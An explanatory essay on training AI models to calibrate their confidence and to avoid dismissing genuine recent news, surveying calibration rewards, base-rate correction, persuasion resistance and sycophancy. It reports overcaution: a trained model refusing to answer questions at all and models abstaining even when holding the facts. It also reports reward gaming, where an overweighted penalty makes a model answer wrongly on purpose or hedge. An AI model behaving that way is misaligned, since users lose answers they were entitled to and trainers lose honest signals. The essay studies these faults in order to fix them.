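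Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to this reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state its confidence along with its answer:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose a model judges a video fake, and verdicts like this one are right 70% of the time. The reward depends on the confidence it states:

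| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model's expected reward is highest when it states 70%, the true figure. In general, if p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, and the first grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the likelier verdict and stating its true probability. Answering "real" here, with an accurate 30% confidence, would give an expected reward of only 0.09.

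The Brier term must not outweigh the correctness term, though. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if it does, a model can sometimes get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. Suppose the Brier term has a weight of 3 and the best verdict is 60% likely to be right. The expected reward for an honest answer is then 0.6 − 3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.12. If the grader counts "I can't tell" as wrong, a model that says so with 0% confidence gets 0, so it learns to hedge. With a weight of 1, the expected reward for the honest answer is 0.36, which is higher than the reward for hedging.

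Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. They then measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

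| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Accuracy on other sets | Gap on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR almost removed the gap on the kind of question it was trained on, with little or no loss of accuracy. It halved the gap on other questions to 21 points, which is still large. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes how to train a model's confidence both before and after it reasons, likewise reports that calibration outside the training data remains difficult.

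A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is less confident when it is wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so it rarely rewarded low confidence. When they applied RLCR to a newer Qwen model, the gap shrank, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. An assistant with this fault would sound about equally sure of its correct dismissals and its false ones.

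Their remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then set a confidence target for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model succeeds in 30 of the 50 attempts, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at every target level, but learns the reasoning only from right answers. On 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems, this preparation improved calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

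None of these experiments involved judging whether evidence was authentic. The reward would be easy to adapt to that task, because a model can state the probability that an item is fabricated. The Brier term would be enough on its own, since the model can't change whether the item is fake.

### Calibrated for the wrong mix

Even a perfectly trained model learns probabilities that hold for its training data. *Defake-o3* (2026) describes an image detector trained on 8,000 real and 8,000 generated pictures. An equal split is convenient for training, but few users see real and generated pictures in equal numbers.

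Suppose a certain blur is nine times as common in generated pictures as in real ones. In a training set that is half fake, 90% of the pictures with this blur are fake, so the Brier term trains the model to assign them a 90% probability of being fake. If only one in ten of the pictures that users send is fake, the odds that a blurred one is fake are 1/9 × 9, or 1, which is a probability of 50%. The model would be badly overconfident because it would still assign the 90% that training rewarded.

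A developer who knows both base rates can correct the answer without retraining:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a fake in use ÷ odds of a fake in training)

Here that gives odds of 9 × (1/9 ÷ 1) = 1, or a 50% probability. The base rate among real requests is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate a correction from a sample of them. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that adding one learned constant to a detector's scores substantially improved its accuracy on images from many generators. The constant corrected detectors that labeled too many generated images as real. A constant with the opposite sign could help a model like Claude Fable 5, which labeled too many real portraits as AI-generated.

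The same problem arises when a model has to decide how far to trust a document it is given. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested 13 methods for deciding between a document and a model's own knowledge. For each question, they changed only whether the document was right, and they scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With a Qwen model, methods that mostly followed the document scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Methods that relied on the model's memory avoided the lowest scores but failed to use many correct documents.

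Pham and Tran proved that any fixed rule has this weakness, because the best rule depends on how often documents are right. Their system takes that frequency as a setting. It has the model write notes from its training, estimates how reliable each note is, and commits to an answer only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. It scored 45.3 overall, against 29.4 for the best other method.

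However, the gains disappeared on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge, as Pham and Tran had predicted. This is usually the case with breaking news, where an assistant has only the source and the base rate to go on and should give its own memory almost no weight. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes training a model to fall back on its own knowledge when retrieved text is unreliable. This makes sense for settled facts, but a model usually has no knowledge of this morning's news to fall back on.

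### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Developers have good reasons to train assistants not to give in to users who are wrong. But *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) showed that models trained only to resist persuasion do poorly at accepting it when it would improve their answers.

They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several different replies, and the debate continued separately from each one. Replies that led to more right answers later in the debate scored higher. By comparing replies to the same message, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues got examples of two kinds: a model rightly standing its ground, and a model rightly changing its mind. They trained some models on one kind only and others on an equal mix, then tested them on new debates:

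| Model and training | Kept a right answer under bad persuasion | Adopted a right answer under good persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Trained on both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only for resistance made both models reject most correct information. The larger model didn't become better at keeping right answers in this test, and in some training runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions at all, much like an assistant that hedges about everything. Balanced training made both models better at keeping right answers and at accepting correct information.

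This is encouraging, but the way the trained models decided is a problem for news. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the smaller model's decisions to switch or stay using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It switched when it rated the alternative as more plausible. That works well for trivia, because the right answer was usually in the model's training data, but it works poorly for events after the training cutoff, which the model may rate as very unlikely even when they are real.

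Later work found it harder to balance resistance to pressure with openness to correction when the correction came as evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models on four datasets. In one condition, a user merely insisted that a right answer was wrong. In the other, the model had given a wrong answer and received a reference note supporting the right one. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B against pressure cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but also cut the rate at which it corrected its own errors from genuine evidence by 54 points.

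Ma and colleagues then trained on both kinds of example together. This helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities didn't improve together. The parts of the models that produced the two behaviors overlapped substantially, which may explain why training on one often affected the other.

Current commercial models show the same pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models exam questions together with a suggested answer. On half of the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and on the other half, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also resisted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, adopting them only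 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned models only against deferring to the user also made them follow reliable sources less.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a user's claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's actual result, even though anyone can type such a claim. Training should therefore include examples of the same evidence in both forms, and reward the model for relying more on what it fetched itself than on what a user says it would find. But the model should not treat the user's version as proof of a trick, which is how Gemini 3 treated Karpathy's articles.

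These experiments measured whether models accept corrections. This is closely related to false dismissal, but a model can decline a correction without claiming that the evidence for it is forged.

### Training for a world that has moved on

An assistant also has to learn when to stop trusting what it learned earlier. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a simple game and small models they trained from scratch. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The probability that the lock has changed rises to 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

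Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as these probabilities suggest, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After the researchers rewarded them only for winning, the models chose it 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Their choices were better but no longer reflected the probabilities. Rewarding an assistant only for correct verdicts might similarly teach it to sound certain whenever one verdict is somewhat more likely.

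The researchers also made the hammer rarer in the games the models first learned from. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Training made the hammer even rarer, because the key still usually worked and kept earning rewards. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to use it.

An assistant that almost never accepts startling news may have the same difficulty. If it calls every such article fake during training, the reward can never reinforce acceptance. A developer could first show it examples of the right response, as Wang and colleagues did for expressing low confidence, and then begin reinforcement learning.

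Real news is awkward training material because the next model's training data may already include it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses invented events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models generated the events, and people checked them for consistency, such as whether a typhoon's damage matched its wind speed.

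Their training method has two stages. First, the model is trained on invented news articles about the events. Then it is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. If the articles cover the question, the better answer uses the new fact, and the worse one is outdated, made up or an unnecessary "I don't know". If the articles don't cover it, "I don't know" is the better answer. Pairs of this second kind were 40% of those about the invented events.

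After training on 542 facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.7% of questions about the events correctly. The best methods that instead put the facts in the prompt reached 63.3%. Several other methods, which looked the facts up in a database, reached only 17.1% because the model declined to answer 72.5% of the time. The lookup often failed to find the relevant facts, which explains some of the refusals, but Zheng and colleagues report that the model also declined to answer when it had them.

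Abstaining reduces false dismissal when a model has no evidence. If ChatGPT had said on the morning of Maduro's capture that it couldn't confirm the news without searching, it would have avoided giving the user a false denial. When a model already has good reports, abstaining is still a way of dismissing them, though a less obvious one.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less likely to decline questions it has no way to answer. Zheng and colleagues tested models on 258 such questions. Llama declined 81% of them before training, 69% after training on the invented events alone, and 83% when the training also included general examples. Olmo 3's rate fell from 77% to 66% even with the general examples.

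The method puts particular events into a model's memory. It doesn't teach the model how to treat events it has never heard of, and mishandling those is what causes false dismissal. A developer could also use invented events to teach this, by showing the model a well-sourced report of one unfamiliar typhoon and a badly sourced report of another, and rewarding it for believing the first more. But if every startling report in training comes from an invented world, a model that notices this may learn that startling reports are usually fiction.

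### Instructions without retraining

Instructions are easier to change than a model, and one of the few tests that measured belief in true recent news involved them. Guo and colleagues used 214,646 fact-checked claims to describe the persuasion strategies of misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. Their full briefing combines this description with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false.

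They tried the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, using 40 true claims and 240 invented ones about events after its training cutoff. The model's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale, while its rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The full briefing also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief in true claims, which the description alone had lowered, and reduced its belief in false ones.

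People's belief in true claims also stayed steady. The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions, and the average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every condition. The full briefing did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones overall, but on unfamiliar topics it widened the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.42 points.

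This is promising evidence that an instruction can reduce both errors at once in models. But the models were playing survey respondents rather than answering users, and another AI wrote every false claim, so the models may have recognized those claims by their wording. The briefing is also about persuasive techniques, which is little help in judging a silent video.

A simpler approach is to tell the model today's date. In the system prompts it published for its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic gave the date and the training cutoff, and told Claude to use web search for events after the cutoff. Without a search tool, Claude was supposed to neither confirm nor deny claims about such events. An assistant that followed this rule could not have told a user that Maduro's capture didn't happen.

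Zhang and Stadie's test showed that a date alone is not enough. The rule against denial also tells the model what to conclude from its own ignorance. The rule works only if the model recognises that an event falls after its cutoff. A published prompt shows what a company asked for, but not how often the model complied.

Developers also publish broader guidance that they use in training. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty, especially when it would affect what the user does. Both companies tell their models to treat instructions in documents, search results and other tool outputs as information rather than commands.

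That last rule protects users from hidden instructions in web pages, but it concerns what the assistant obeys, not what it believes. A page can contain both an instruction the assistant should ignore and an accurate report it should believe. If a model learns to treat "untrusted" as "untrue", a sensible security rule could lead it to dismiss genuine evidence. Training examples could prevent this by including genuine reports on pages that also contain hidden instructions.

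### What a good reply would look like

Low confidence can also be a signal to look further. *SAVOR* (2026) describes a model that, when unsure, zooms in on part of an image before it answers or abstains. The method was designed to stop models from describing things that aren't in a picture. A model that is unsure whether evidence is authentic could similarly search for other records of the event before it answers.

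Suppose a user uploads a short video of a road bridge collapsing that morning and asks whether it is real. The video is genuine, but the assistant doesn't know that. Assume that 20% of such clips turn out to be fabricated or mislabelled. Without search, the assistant should put the chance that this one is fabricated or mislabelled close to 20%, and tell the user that not having heard of the collapse isn't evidence either way.

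With search, it finds a second video from the opposite bank that shows the same lorry stopping at the same gap. If such a match is ten times as likely when the first video is genuine, the odds fall to 0.025, or a probability of about 2%. The assistant might then reply, with links to what it found:

> This is very probably real. I think there's about a 2% chance that the video is fabricated or shows a different bridge. The local newspaper reports that the bridge collapsed at around 8 this morning. I also found a video that seems to be from someone else, filmed from the opposite bank, which shows the same white lorry stopping just before the gap. I searched for older copies of your video and found none, but that's weak evidence for a clip this new. I haven't seen the original file, and I don't know who filmed it. The video also doesn't show why the bridge fell or whether anyone was hurt. I'd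 be much less sure if both videos came from the same person, or if the newspaper withdrew its report. If you know who filmed yours, you could ask whether they still have the original.
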